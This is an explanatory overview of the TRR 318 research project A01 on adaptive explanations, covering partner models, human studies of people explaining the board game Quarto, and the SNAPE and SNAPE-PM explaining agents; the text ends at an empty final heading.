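# Adaptive explanation generation and partner models in TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability" (Project A01)

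## The project, its concepts and the earlier research behind it

TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability" is a research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany. Its roughly 75 researchers, from seven disciplines, study how an AI system and its user can develop an explanation together, according to TRR 318's *Developing Explanations Together*. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, has financed the centre since July 2021 and approved around 14 million euros for a second term, according to Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*.

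Project A01, "Adaptive explanation generation", is one of about twenty sub-projects in TRR 318. It studies how people adapt an explanation to their listener during a conversation, and how a computer agent could do the same. Most systems in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable, give every user the same explanation in a single turn. A01 starts from everyday explanations between people, in which an explainer explains something (the explanandum) to an explainee and reacts when the explainee nods, asks questions or looks blank.

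### People and phases

The project joins psychology, linguistics and computer science. Paderborn University's record for the first phase, *TRR 318*, lists Heike Buhl, Katharina Rohlfing and Stefan Kopp as its leaders. Buhl works on educational and developmental psychology at Paderborn, Rohlfing is professor of psycholinguistics there and spokesperson of the whole centre, and Kopp belongs to the Social Cognitive Systems group at Bielefeld. The university's record for the second phase, *TRR 318-2*, lists Buhl, Rohlfing and an unnamed external leader, presumably Kopp, whom the centre still lists as a leader of A01.

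Much of A01's groundwork comes from Hendrik Buschmeier's work with Kopp, but Buschmeier holds no post in the project. His staff page at Paderborn University lists him as leader of two other TRR 318 projects, A02 and B07. He runs A02 with Angela Grimminger and Petra Wagner. According to TRR 318's *Project A02*, the project studies how people, and later machines, recognise whether an explainee is following. His contribution to A01 consists of this related research, the earlier models, and publications co-written with A01's members.

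The first phase ran from July 2021 to December 2025. The team planned to observe and interview about 300 people in explanatory conversations and to build a computational model from the results. This phase produced the studies of partner models and the explaining agents SNAPE and SNAPE-PM. The second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029. The researchers are adding a self-model, the explainer's picture of themselves and their current role in the conversation. They are also studying role perception, or how the partners see their roles, and metacommunication, or talk about the conversation itself ("Shall I go over that again?"). According to TRR 318's *Project A01*, they want to find out how far explainers put these inner models into words.

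### The partner model and Quarto

A partner model is the explainer's changing representation of what the explainee knows, can follow at the moment and is willing to contribute. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), by Kopp's group, builds on a 2016 description by the learning researcher Pierre Dillenbourg and colleagues, who see a partner model as a mosaic of fragments, with different kinds of interaction requiring different fragments. Some fragments are dispositional and concern the partner's long-term knowledge, skills or traits, for example that an explainee plays a lot of chess. Others are situational and concern what the partner understands, does or intends in the present conversation, for example that she has just stopped following the explanation.

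Cognitive adaptivity means forming and revising the partner model, and interactive adaptivity means changing what one says, and how, as the dialogue unfolds. Kopp's group treats them as two halves of a cycle. The explainer first works out what the explainee knows and then decides how to respond, and each cycle produces one turn of the explanation. The cycle repeats until the explanandum is grounded, which means that the explainer treats it as understood and shared.

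The boundary between cognitive and interactive adaptivity has shifted slightly. In its description of the first phase, the DFG assigned the partner model that exists before a dialogue to cognitive adaptivity, and the adjustment of that model during the dialogue to interactive adaptivity. On the project's current page, cognitive adaptivity covers both the model and its adjustment, and interactive adaptivity covers only the explainer's outward behaviour. Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, a doctoral dissertation from the project, applies interactive adaptivity to both partners, on the view that explainees also shape an explanation, which is known as co-construction.

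A01 draws on Fisher's analyses of game explanations, consultations before children's operations, and ECOLANG, a corpus that links explainees' questions to how well they later recalled new words. Buhl and her colleague Viviane Gladow also interviewed 26 primary school teachers, university lecturers and physicians about how they assess the people they explain things to, as TRR 318 reports. The project's studies of game explanations and its explaining agents, however, centre on one board game, Quarto. Two players share a four-by-four board and sixteen pieces. Each piece is light or dark, tall or short, round or square, and solid or hollow at the top, and every combination of these properties occurs once. On each turn, a player places the piece the opponent has chosen on an empty square, then chooses the piece the opponent must place next. The first player to complete a row, column or diagonal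 of four pieces that share at least one property, such as four tall ones, wins.

Suppose Mira is explaining the game to Jonas. She knows he plays chess, so she assumes he is familiar with board games, skips the preliminaries and begins with how to win. Jonas asks, "So I try to get four of my colour in a line?" He has understood that lines matter, but his chess experience, which she expected to help, has also led him to think that each player has a colour. Mira shows cognitive adaptivity when she revises her picture of him in response to the question. She shows interactive adaptivity when she drops her plan to go through the four properties and instead tells him that neither player owns the pieces and that she will choose the one he has to place. Her new explanation produces further evidence, because Jonas nods slowly and says nothing. Mira is unsure what the nod means, so she hands him a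 piece and asks where he would put it. She will learn more about what he has understood from his move than she did from the nod.

In *Adaptation*, Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) describe the same exchange in terms from research on tutoring. Monitoring means watching for signs of the partner's progress, and scaffolding means giving support that fits it. They want the explainee's substantive contributions, which add content of their own as Jonas's question does, to count most. They report that early XAI systems mostly treated the user's characteristics as fixed and that more recent ones have only begun to adapt during the explanation. In *Models of the situation, the explanandum, and the interaction partner*, Buhl, Vollmer and colleagues (2026) describe the partner model alongside a model of the situation in which the conversation takes place and a model of the explanandum.

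### What feedback reveals, and what there is to understand

Mira's trouble with the nod is a general one, because a nod can mean either "I understand" or "go on". A01 and its predecessors sort such signals with a scheme that the linguists Jens Allwood, Joakim Nivre and Elisabeth Ahlsén published in 1992. The scheme has four levels. The lowest is contact, which is whether the listener is present and engaged at all. The second is perception, which is whether she takes in the words, even if she doesn't follow them. The third is understanding, and the highest is attitude, which is whether she accepts or approves of what she has understood.

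Success at one level is evidence of success at the levels below it, which the literature calls downward evidence. Someone who asks "So you choose the piece for me?" has evidently heard the sentence and is taking part in the conversation. When a level fails, the levels above it fail too, a principle called upward completion. If Jonas is looking out of the window and has not heard the rule, he has not understood it and cannot have an opinion on it. Buschmeier and Kopp (2019) added a further inference to their model of the listener, based on the assumption that listeners cooperate. If a listener signals only that she has heard something, when she could as easily have signalled that she understood it, the speaker has some reason to think that she did not understand.

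Attitude, the top level, matters less in A01 than it would elsewhere. Kopp's group expects it to come up rarely in explanations and hardly at all in explanations of a board game, since the rules of Quarto contain little to approve or disapprove of. This simplifies the modelling, but studying Quarto gives no guidance on explanations that the explainee has reason to dispute, such as those for a refused loan or a recommended operation.

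*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl et al., 2023), a paper by twenty members of the centre, divides understanding into comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. In Quarto, a beginner with shallow comprehension can repeat that four pieces with a common property win. Deep comprehension would include seeing why choosing a piece for the opponent is the dangerous part of a turn. A beginner with shallow enabledness can make legal moves, while a player with deep enabledness can find a piece that is safe to hand over in a position she has never seen.

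According to Buschmeier and colleagues, explanations usually begin with shallow understanding, and comprehension and enabledness depend on each other as they grow. For example, someone may grasp the danger of handing over a piece only after losing a game that way. The distinction is useful for judging A01's agents. An agent that keeps a list of rules and estimates how well the explainee has grasped each one mainly tracks comprehension. Testing explainees with a questionnaire about the rules also measures something different from having them play against an opponent.

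### The attentive speaker

Years before TRR 318 began, Buschmeier and Kopp had built a computer agent that ran a simpler version of the same cycle. They called it an attentive speaker in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction* (2018). This virtual character told people about calendar appointments, and they answered mainly with backchannels, short signals such as "okay", "mhm" or a nod that do not take over the turn.

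The agent modelled the listener's contact, perception, understanding, acceptance and agreement (the last two divide the level of attitude). Understanding, for example, could be low, medium or high. Buschmeier and Kopp assumed that the listener knows her own state for certain and that only the speaker is uncertain about it. In their notation, *b*<sub>S</sub>(B<sub>L</sub>(*U* = high)) is the probability that speaker S assigns to listener L believing her own understanding *U* to be high. The agent could therefore consider high understanding likely, medium possible and low improbable.

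A dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that estimates hidden states from successive observations, computed the updates. After each short stretch of speech, the network used the properties of the listener's feedback and some context, such as how difficult the last utterance had been, to compute new probabilities for the five quantities and for whether the information was grounded. These probabilities were the starting assumptions for the next stretch. The links between the quantities followed the ladder, so signs of poor perception also lowered the estimate of understanding.

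The agent planned its speech in the same small portions, generating one increment at a time, each roughly the length of a phrase spoken in one breath. Before generating the next, it checked the latest estimate of the listener's state. If understanding seemed to be declining, it could repeat the last increment or add redundant information while the utterance was still under way. At the end of each announcement, it continued, repeated the whole announcement, or, if the estimate was too unclear to decide, asked the listener which she preferred. When the estimate of understanding stayed unsatisfactory for some time, the agent tried to prompt a reaction by pausing, looking at the listener or saying "okay?".

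*Combining Incremental Language Generation and Incremental Speech Synthesis for Adaptive Information Presentation* (Buschmeier, Baumann and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier system that could change course mid-utterance. Participants in an evaluation rated it more natural than one system that kept talking through an interruption and another that only paused.

For the 2018 study, the researchers recruited 36 students in Bielefeld and assigned twelve to each of three agents. One agent was the attentive speaker. The other two ignored all feedback; one asked after every announcement whether to continue or repeat, and the other carried on without asking. The researchers told all participants that they could not talk freely with the agent but could give feedback, which it might take into account. Participants listened to six blocks of two or three announcements and after each block wrote the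 appointments into a paper calendar from memory. The attentive speaker was only partly automatic, because a hidden human operator watched the participant and typed in what kind of signal she had given. The study therefore tested how the agent reasoned about feedback and reacted to it, but not whether a machine could recognise the signals by itself.

People gave the agents feedback similar to what they give each other. The 33 usable recordings contained 734 signals, most of the verbal ones "okay", "mhm" or "ja" and most of the gestures nods. How much feedback people gave depended strongly on the agent. Listeners of the attentive speaker produced on average 1.97 signals per announcement, against 0.65 for the agent that simply carried on. For the agent that always asked, Buschmeier and Kopp report a mean of 0.1 and a median of 0.41. These cannot both be right, because a median of 0.41 requires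 a mean of at least about 0.2. The error does not change the comparison with the attentive speaker, whose least active listener (1.65) still gave far more feedback than the most active listener of the asking agent (0.92).

The attentive speaker got more feedback than the agent without adaptation even when prompted signals are left out. It gave 1.8 cues for feedback per announcement, and listeners responded to 61 per cent of them within four seconds, but 46 per cent of the listeners' signals came without a preceding cue. That makes 0.91 unprompted signals per announcement, compared with 0.65 signals in total for the agent without adaptation. The margin is modest for groups of this size. Buschmeier and Kopp think the listeners of the agent without adaptation noticed that their feedback had no effect and stopped giving it early on.

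In the questionnaire afterwards, listeners rated the attentive speaker higher than the other two agents at helping them resolve difficulties in understanding and at recognising whether they had understood. But on the item "The agent was attentive to me and adapted to my needs", it scored no higher than the agent that asked each time, so direct questions can also come across as adaptation. Buschmeier and Kopp did not report in this paper how well people remembered the appointments. In 2019 they added that the attentive speaker had communicated more efficiently than the asking agent. The agent that never adapted was even more efficient, though people found it less helpful.

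### From attentive speaking to explaining

In this agent, "incremental" described how the speaker produced speech. Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026), in the book *Social explainable AI*, use the word more broadly, for an explanation that builds on both partners' contributions as they adapt to each other. In a chapter of that book, *Incremental communication*, Wrede, Buschmeier and colleagues (2026) discuss compositional, standard and processual accounts of how people communicate incrementally, and apply the first two to communication with computers. The broader sense matters for A01 because the calendar agent's listeners could only signal how well they were following. Unlike Jonas, they could not ask a question that would change what came next.

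An explainer also has more to decide than whether to repeat. Kopp's group keeps the estimate of the explainee's knowledge as the most detailed part of the partner model, since understanding is the goal, and adds four further quantities:

- Expertise is familiarity with the wider field. Someone who has played dozens of board games but never Quarto has it. It stays constant during the conversation and affects how deep the explainer goes and which words she can use.
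- Cognitive load is the demand on the explainee's working memory. Experts tend to have less of it, but even a practised player may struggle when tired or distracted, and then simpler sentences help.
- Attentiveness covers contact and perception, the lower rungs of the ladder. It bears on the choice of repair. An explainee whose mind has wandered needs to hear the same thing again, whereas one who listened closely and still did not follow gains more from a rephrasing or a comparison.
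- Cooperativeness is the willingness to take an active part, and it shows in substantive feedback. A cooperative explainee raises her own uncertainties, so the explainer can spend fewer steps on drawing her out or going deeper unasked.

The ladder connects attentiveness and cooperativeness. Anyone who contributes actively must be paying attention, and the explainer can expect less cooperativeness when attentiveness is low.

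None of the four is strictly necessary for producing an explanation, but Kopp's group hypothesised that explanations improve when an agent takes them into account. The group drew support from earlier findings that people's expectations, experience and stereotypes affect how they talk to a partner. It also wanted to represent uncertainty about the partner, as the attentive speaker had. SNAPE, the group's first explaining agent, had lost that uncertainty by sorting explainees' features into fixed categories. An unexpected question may leave the explainer less sure of the partner than before, and a fixed category cannot represent that change. In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) therefore returned to Bayesian updating for the successor agent.

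## What studies of human explainers found

Mira revised her picture of Jonas as soon as he asked about "his" colour, but research on tutoring suggests that many explainers would not have. In 2004 Michelene Chi and colleagues found that tutors, especially inexperienced ones, overestimated what their students knew and overlooked their false beliefs. *Changes in Partner Models* (Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing, 2024) cites three reasons for such failures from work by Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl on instructional explanations. Explainers tend to assume that others know what they know, they seldom look for signs of what the listener has understood, and explaining is so demanding that it leaves them little attention for the listener's knowledge and motivation. In an earlier study by Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, tutors who received details of a student's prior knowledge did adapt to it, and the students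 misunderstood less and learned more.

The A01 team wanted to learn how explainers form a picture of their partner when nobody gives them one. They recorded people explaining Quarto in German and built the ADEX corpus (Adaptive Dialogical Explanations) from three studies. In the first, 64 pairs talked freely. In the other two, explainers spoke with student assistants trained either to listen passively (41 explanations) or to participate actively (43 explanations).

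### How the explainer's picture changes

Buhl and colleagues analysed 59 pairs who talked freely. They randomly assigned the roles of explainer and explainee among 118 people, mostly students, with a mean age of 25. The explainers, who did not know their partners, prepared with any sources they liked and then had to explain the game Quarto so that the partner could win. The explainees were told to take an active part. The pairs did not have the game in front of them, so they could not point at pieces or try out moves. The explanations lasted 5.5 minutes on average, ranging from 2.3 to 12.3 minutes. Before and after explaining, the explainers rated seven statements about their partners from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

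| Dimension | Statement about the partner | Before | After | Reliability of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "is a real game expert" | 3.38 | 4.34 | p < .05 |
| Co-construction | "can contribute proficiently to explanations" | 5.46 | 6.14 | p < .01 |
| Cooperation | "is cooperative" | 5.92 | 6.39 | p < .001 |
| Interest in the explanation | "finds the explanation very interesting" | 4.86 | 5.27 | p < .05 |
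| Mood | "is in a good mood" | 5.63 | 5.92 | p < .10 |
| Intrinsic motivation | "likes playing games" | 5.61 | 5.71 | not significant |
| Extrinsic motivation | "plays to be better than others" | 3.78 | 3.42 | not significant |

On average, the explainers rated their partners more favourably afterwards, though in some pairs the ratings fell. In their abstract, Buhl and colleagues list mood among the changes, but the change in mood was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

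The largest shift was in knowledge, but its size is the least certain. With 59 pairs and the reported standard deviations (1.30 and 1.28), a rise of 0.96 would give a t value, the statistic for comparing the two means, of at least 2.86. Buhl and colleagues report 2.32, so one of these figures must be wrong, and the true rise may be well below a full point. The statement is also about expertise in games generally, which nobody gains in five minutes. The explainers were therefore probably correcting a first guess about a stranger, and the rating is weak evidence of how much Quarto the partner had learned.

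Other features of the design limit what the shifts can show. Each dimension was measured with a single statement. The study had no comparison group that only chatted for five minutes, and a friendly chat might also have raised the ratings for cooperation and mood. Because the explainees had been asked to take an active part, they may have seemed more cooperative than listeners usually do.

### Which contributions go with which ratings

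To find out what might drive the changes, the researchers transcribed the recordings and divided the explainees' speech into speaker moves, a unit from tutoring research that covers a statement of a single idea within one speaker's turn. To classify a move, coders need to know what the pair has already covered. An explainee who says "a row of four" just after the explainer has said it is repeating. If she puts the rule into her own words, she is paraphrasing, and if she pulls together at least two earlier points, she is summarising. She uses factual questions to ask about the game and reassurance questions, such as "Really?", to express surprise or check that she heard correctly. Remarks about a wish, a feeling or one's own state of knowledge, such as "I would be able to do it now", were coded as mentalising. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

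The explainees asked 352 factual questions and made 228 mentalising remarks. They paraphrased the explainer 100 times and added information to a topic already under discussion 97 times. This work did not count backchannels as moves, so it complements the earlier attentive speaker, which dealt almost only with backchannels.

Summarising (r = .32), asking factual questions (.31) and paraphrasing the explainer (.27) correlated with higher ratings for co-construction after the explanation. Explainers rated partners as more interested if they paraphrased (.26) or asked reassurance questions (.26), and as being in a better mood if they summarised (.29). No move correlated reliably with knowledge, cooperation or either kind of motivation, although Buhl and colleagues had also expected people who asked factual questions and paraphrased to seem more knowledgeable.

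These results are weak. The researchers calculated 91 correlations, of which six were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce four or five. They had predicted four of the six, which counts in the results' favour. However, the link between reassurance questions and interest rests on only 14 such questions across all 59 conversations.

The team then ran regressions to check whether the moves still predicted the later rating after controlling for the earlier one. Paraphrasing (β = .27) and reassurance questions (.26) still predicted interest. Summarising (.24) still predicted mood, although the explainer's first impression of the partner's mood was a stronger predictor (.43). For co-construction, where the simple correlations had been strongest, none of the three moves remained a significant predictor. The models explained between 8 and 26 per cent of the variation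 in the later ratings.

Even the remaining links do not show that the explainee's moves changed how the explainer saw the explainee, because an explainer who likes her partner may pause more often and so invite more questions. Buhl and colleagues also did not compare the explainers' ratings with the explainees' actual knowledge, interest or mood, so we cannot tell whether more favourable partner models were more accurate.

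### What explainees add to the content

In *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations*, Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues (2023) used 51 of the free conversations to map what people talk about when they explain Quarto. From these conversations they drew up a list of 69 pieces of content, which they call nodes, and grouped them into ten blocks, such as the board, the pieces, the turns and the goal. Earlier maps of this kind relied on a tutor explaining alone, so they left out whatever a listener might bring up.

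The blocks follow a loose order. Explainers tend to begin with the name and type of game, move on to the board and pieces, then to the goal and the turns, and finish with tactical tips. Comparisons with other games can come at any point, and 61 per cent of the explanations included one with Connect Four. The researchers found hardly any fixed sequences within the blocks. Explainers preferred concrete contrasts to general categories. The words "tall" and "small" came up in about 94 per cent of the conversations, and "height" in 43 per cent. The two points that most often needed extended discussion, each in 28 of the 51 conversations, were that a line takes four pieces and that players choose pieces for their opponents, which is the rule Jonas had missed.

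On average, the explainers mentioned 49 per cent of the nodes and the explainees 20 per cent. In all but one conversation, the explainee raised at least one node before the explainer did, and explainees raised 4.2 nodes first on average. The explainers took up 72 per cent of these new topics at once and another 9 per cent later, but ignored the rest. When Fisher extended the analysis to all 64 pairs, 68 per cent of the explainees' new topics were raised as factual questions, so explainees mostly add topics by asking about something the explainer has not yet covered.

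The study with passive listeners excluded such contributions. Three trained assistants, who already knew the game, gave only neutral backchannels while 41 people explained Quarto to them. The explanations lasted 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5. The explainers made 18 moves on average instead of 37, used 5.2 different kinds of move instead of 8.2, and covered 37 per cent of the nodes instead of 49.

Fisher regards this as the first experimental evidence of interactive adaptivity in explanations. It is the strongest sign in the corpus that the explainee's behaviour affects the explainer's, because the researchers controlled the explainee's behaviour instead of only observing it. But they compared two separate studies and did not randomly assign explainers to an active or a passive partner. Part of the drop also occurred because explainers had fewer questions to answer. A more telling result is that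 explainers reworded their own statements 5.8 times on average with an active partner and only 1.3 times with a passive one. They did not make up for the silence by asking more questions, and in both studies they checked the partner's understanding about once per explanation. This fits the finding from tutoring that explainers seldom look for evidence of understanding.

Fisher and Rohlfing treat the number of nodes covered as a measure of quality, though they concede that good explanations are selective. A short explanation focused on choosing the opponent's piece might help a beginner more than one that covers every rule. The data from the free pairs also complicate their argument, because the number of moves the explainer made best predicted how much a pair covered together. The number of substantive moves by the explainee added nothing significant to that prediction. Fisher and Rohlfing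 suspect that the timing of contributions matters as well as the number.

For the third study, the team gave four assistants a script of typical moves, based partly on correlations that Buhl and colleagues had found. In 43 explanations, the assistants covered 22 per cent of the nodes and made 15.6 moves on average, compared with 21 per cent and 17.3 for the unscripted explainees. Neither difference was significant. An active listener who behaves much the same way each time is useful for later experiments, but Fisher notes that assistants who already know the game may speak up later than real beginners would.

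### Hospital consultations and unfamiliar objects

Little is at stake when people explain Quarto in a laboratory, and everyone involved knows that explaining is the task. For *Exploring Monological and Dialogical Phases in Naturally Occurring Explanations* (2022), Fisher, Lohmer and colleagues recorded eleven consultations at a children's surgery clinic in Bielefeld, where doctors explained planned operations to families without instructions from the researchers. They divided the talk into monological phases, in which one person speaks and the others give at most backchannels, and dialogical phases, in which the speakers take turns.

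Monological phases filled 73.5 per cent of the time. Every consultation began with a monological phase from the doctor, but this opening phase was the longest in only three consultations. Monological and dialogical phases then alternated. The doctors started 75 of the 85 monological phases, while the patients and their parents started 52 of the 78 dialogical ones. Doctors explained the operation itself in both types of phase. The findings are evidence against a design in which a system delivers its whole explanation first and takes questions at the end. Fisher and colleagues caution that all the data came from one hospital, where consultations may follow an established routine because the family has to give its consent.

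Fisher and colleagues examined whether explainees learn more when they take part, which neither the hospital recordings nor the move counts from Quarto show. They studied 20 English-speaking pairs from the ECOLANG corpus. In each pair, one partner learned about 12 unusual objects, such as tools, animals and instruments, from videos, then told the other about them, once with the objects on hand and once without. Afterwards the explainees judged whether pictures and spoken names matched, and got 80 per cent right on average. They had asked an average of 29 questions each, ranging from 9 to 73.

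Only questions about an object's name asked while the object was in front of the explainee were reliably related to the score. Explainees who asked more of these questions remembered more names (r = .60). Questions about names asked in the object's absence had no significant link to the score, so hearing a name more often does not seem to be enough. The explainees knew they would be tested on the names, so the most motivated may have both asked more and memorised more. The test covered only names and did not measure whether explainees understood why it is risky to hand an opponent a certain piece.

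### What explainers report about their partners

Interviews can reveal considerations that don't appear in a transcript, but they depend on what people notice and remember about their own thinking. The questionnaire Buhl and colleagues used was based on earlier interviews with explainers. Gladow and Buhl (2026) used interviews as their main method in *Partner models of explainers*, presumably in the project's work with 26 teachers, lecturers and physicians. People who explain for a living may well have richer partner models than students who learned Quarto for an experiment, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

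Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, including Buhl (2024), combined interviews with video recall, in which explainers watch a recording of their own explanation and report what they were thinking. The nine explainers began with vague assumptions about the partner, which became firm beliefs as the conversation went on. At first they expected the partner to care mainly about the relevance of the object being explained (what it is for and why it matters). Later they also assumed an interest in its architecture (how it is built and works). They often ended the explanation even though they believed the partner still had gaps in knowledge.

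Explainers do not always act on an interest they notice. TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning* describes an experiment with 72 participants in which listeners had been told to show interest in either the structure of Quarto or its relevance. The explainers followed these interests only in part, and the share of statements about relevance rose from 28 to 40 per cent.

The recorded dialogues suggest that a partner model should above all keep track of which nodes the pair has covered, who raised them, and whether the explainee has only heard a rule or has restated it in her own words. They also give some support for estimating how ready she is to contribute. The interviews suggest adding her interests, the explainer's confidence in his or her own assumptions, and the gaps that the explainer knows about but decides not to fill. Kopp's group includes knowledge, uncertainty and cooperativeness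 in its partner model, but not interest, even though explainers in both kinds of study revised their view of the explainee's interest. The group's cycle also continues until the explanandum is grounded, whereas the explainers whom Schaffer and colleagues interviewed often stopped sooner.

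## How the explaining agents work, and how they behaved in simulation

Kopp's group has built two agents that run this cycle by calculation, both for explaining Quarto. Robrecht and Kopp presented the first in *SNAPE* (2023), and SNAPE-PM extends it with a fuller partner model (PM). Each agent predicts how much a particular explainee would gain from each possible next step. The researchers wrote the assumptions behind these predictions as short formulas, so a reader can work out on paper how an agent will treat a given explainee.

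### How SNAPE plans an explanation

SNAPE stores facts about Quarto as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Quarto – is – board game". Robrecht and Kopp drew these facts from recorded human explanations and collected them in an ontology, a structured catalogue of information about the game. A smaller knowledge graph holds only the facts that an explainee has to understand. For example, the fact that the board is made of wood is in the ontology but not in the graph, so SNAPE can mention it but doesn't have to.

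The facts in the graph are grouped into blocks taken from the same human explanations, and a partly ordered plan fixes the order of some blocks and leaves the order of others open. For each block, SNAPE sets up a separate Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, the probability that an action leads to a new state, and rewards. The state lists the facts in the block with a level of understanding for each. SNAPE can provide a new fact or deepen one it has already mentioned by repeating it, adding related information or giving an example.

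A block is complete when every fact in it has passed a level of 0.75. At each step, SNAPE loses one point for every fact still below that level, and it earns 100 points for completing the block, so it does best by finishing in few steps. For example, if the explainee has understood one of three facts in a block, SNAPE loses two points per step.

SNAPE chooses each step by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. From the current state, the search follows steps that have looked promising so far, adds one it has not tried, simulates how the explanation continues from there, and uses the result to update its estimates for every step on that path. After many rounds, SNAPE takes the step with the highest expected reward and fills in a sentence template. The explainee can respond with a plus, a minus or nothing. A plus raises the fact's value to 0.9, which counts as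 grounded, and a minus returns it to its initial state. If there is no response, SNAPE relies on its own prediction of what the step achieved. It then runs a new search to choose the next step.

At the end of the block, SNAPE updates its estimates of the explainee's expertise and attentiveness, and the new values change the likely effects of every step in the next block. This makes the problem non-stationary. In a stationary decision process, an action always has the same chances of success, so a program can work out the best policy before the conversation begins. But a policy for explaining to a beginner is no longer useful once the explainee turns out to be an expert. SNAPE therefore builds a new decision problem for each block and solves it during the conversation. Solving one block at a time also keeps the search small enough to run quickly.

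### What SNAPE expects each step to achieve

The predictions depend on four numbers: the explainee's expertise *e*, her attentiveness *a*, the complexity *c* of the fact, and her current level of understanding *u* of it. Robrecht and Kopp assigned high complexity to facts that had often caused confusion in human explanations.

| Step | New level of understanding if the step succeeds | Probability of success |
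|---|---|---|
| Provide | *e* / *c* | 1 |
| Repeat | *u* + (1 − *u*)/*c* × (0.4 + *e*)/2 | 0.9*a* |
| Add information | *u* + (1 − *u*)/*c* × (0.6 + *e*)/2 | 0.6*a* |
| Give an example | *u* + (1 − *u*)/*c* × (0.9 + *e*)/2 | 0.4*a* |

If an explainee has expertise 0.3 and a fact has complexity 2, stating the fact gives a level of 0.3/2 = 0.15. A successful example raises it to 0.15 + (0.85/2) × (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.405, well below 0.75, and a successful repetition raises it only to about 0.30. Robrecht and Kopp assume that an explainee learns more from an example because she has to transfer what she has heard to a new case, but that examples also fail more often. If her attentiveness is also 0.3, an example succeeds with probability 0.12 and a repetition with probability 0.27.

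In this case repetition is the better choice. The fact would pass the threshold after four successful examples or seven successful repetitions, but at these odds the agent would have to expect about 33 attempts with examples and 26 with repetitions. A single piece of positive feedback from the explainee would take the fact past the threshold at once. Feedback therefore affects the estimate of the explainee's understanding far more than SNAPE's own predictions do, at least with a beginner. With an expert, the agent can do without feedback. At an expertise of 0.9, stating a fact of complexity 1 gives a level of 0.9, and SNAPE treats the fact as understood before the explainee has reacted.

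In the formulas, attentiveness multiplies all three probabilities for deepening by the same factor, so it does not affect which of the three moves has the highest expected gain. Robrecht and Kopp do not discuss this consequence. A distracted explainee slows the whole explanation, but her distraction does not lead SNAPE to choose a simple repetition over an example.

### SNAPE with simulated explainees

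Robrecht and Kopp tested SNAPE on simulated explainees named after *Harry Potter* characters. Hermione scores 0.9 on both attentiveness and expertise. Ron knows a lot about games (expertise 0.8) but loses track easily (attentiveness 0.3), and Harry scores 0.3 on both. SNAPE began with one of these profiles as its partner model and then received feedback in one of three patterns. In one pattern, the explainee reacted to 80 per cent of the utterances, mostly positively. In the other two, the explainee reacted to 40 per cent, almost always positively in one and almost always negatively in the other. They ran each of the nine combinations of profile and feedback pattern ten times.

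The same pattern of feedback led SNAPE to roughly the same estimates whatever profile it started from. SNAPE made most of its correction to expertise within the first three blocks and had adjusted attentiveness after four. The update rule guarantees this convergence for attentiveness, because after each block SNAPE averages the old estimate with the share of utterances that drew a reaction, which halves the influence of the starting value. The gap of 0.6 between Hermione's and Harry's profiles shrinks to less than 0.04 in four blocks if both react equally often.

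The rule for expertise is more complicated. Robrecht and Kopp wanted positive feedback on difficult facts to raise the estimate and negative feedback on easy facts to lower it. The printed formula does not do this reliably. For example, four positive reactions to facts of complexity 2 would lower an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.41, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

Two sample dialogues about the board show how SNAPE behaves. Hermione needed four utterances. SNAPE stated three facts, repeating one when she did not react and moving on even though she stayed silent again. Harry, who needed eight, rejected the opening statement that Quarto has a game board. SNAPE turned to the board's fields, said there are sixteen, and compared the board to a net before he reacted positively. It then returned to the fact he had rejected, adding that the board is made of wood. SNAPE can leave a difficulty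 and come back to it, as a human explainer might. But it had no way to find out what Harry's difficulty was, and the remark about wood is unlikely to have helped him.

### How SNAPE-PM estimates the explainee's state

Robrecht, Buhl and Kopp returned to the partner model in a 2024 conference poster, *Inferring Partner Models for Adaptive Explanation Generation*. Robrecht and colleagues described SNAPE-PM in a 2025 preprint. Robrecht also finished a doctoral thesis on the approach that year, according to Universität Bielefeld's *Doctorates*. The preprint's journal version, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling*, followed in 2026.

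SNAPE-PM still tracks the explainee's level of understanding for every fact in the knowledge graph. A dynamic Bayesian network also estimates the explainee's expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness, each as low, medium or high. Explainees can click on a positive or negative smiley or type a question, and the explanation pauses as soon as they click into the text box. These reactions and their absence are the network's only evidence.

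| Feature | Observable signal | Other feature that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Positive feedback | None |
| Cognitive load | Typing time per character and number of deletions, compared with the explainee's own average | Expertise |
| Attentiveness | Feedback of either kind, positive or negative | None |
| Cooperativeness | Substantive feedback | Attentiveness |

Each new estimate combines the previous one with the latest signal. In an invented example, the agent initially considers low, medium and high expertise equally likely, and explainees at these levels give positive feedback with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. After one positive click, the three levels have probabilities of about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. High expertise is now the most likely, but a run of silence would shift probability back towards the lower levels. To make decisions, the agent reduces the three probabilities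 to one expected value between 0 and 1.

SNAPE-PM links expertise to positive feedback because, in an earlier user study with SNAPE, people who rated their own expertise higher also gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback did not correlate with self-rated expertise, so SNAPE-PM ignores it when estimating expertise. This is weak evidence for the most influential quantity in the model. Self-ratings may be wrong, and SNAPE-PM will mistake a beginner who politely clicks the happy face after every sentence for an expert.

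Cognitive load was harder to measure. Researchers who study spoken language infer it from the number of words, the variety of vocabulary and the complexity of sentences, but people who type delete a word where a speaker would repeat it. Robrecht and colleagues therefore used typing behaviour. Typing more slowly than usual and deleting more counts as a sign of higher load, typing faster and deleting less counts as a sign of lower load, and any mixture counts as no signal. If the explainee only clicks on smileys, the agent can infer her load only from her expertise.

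### From the estimates to the next move

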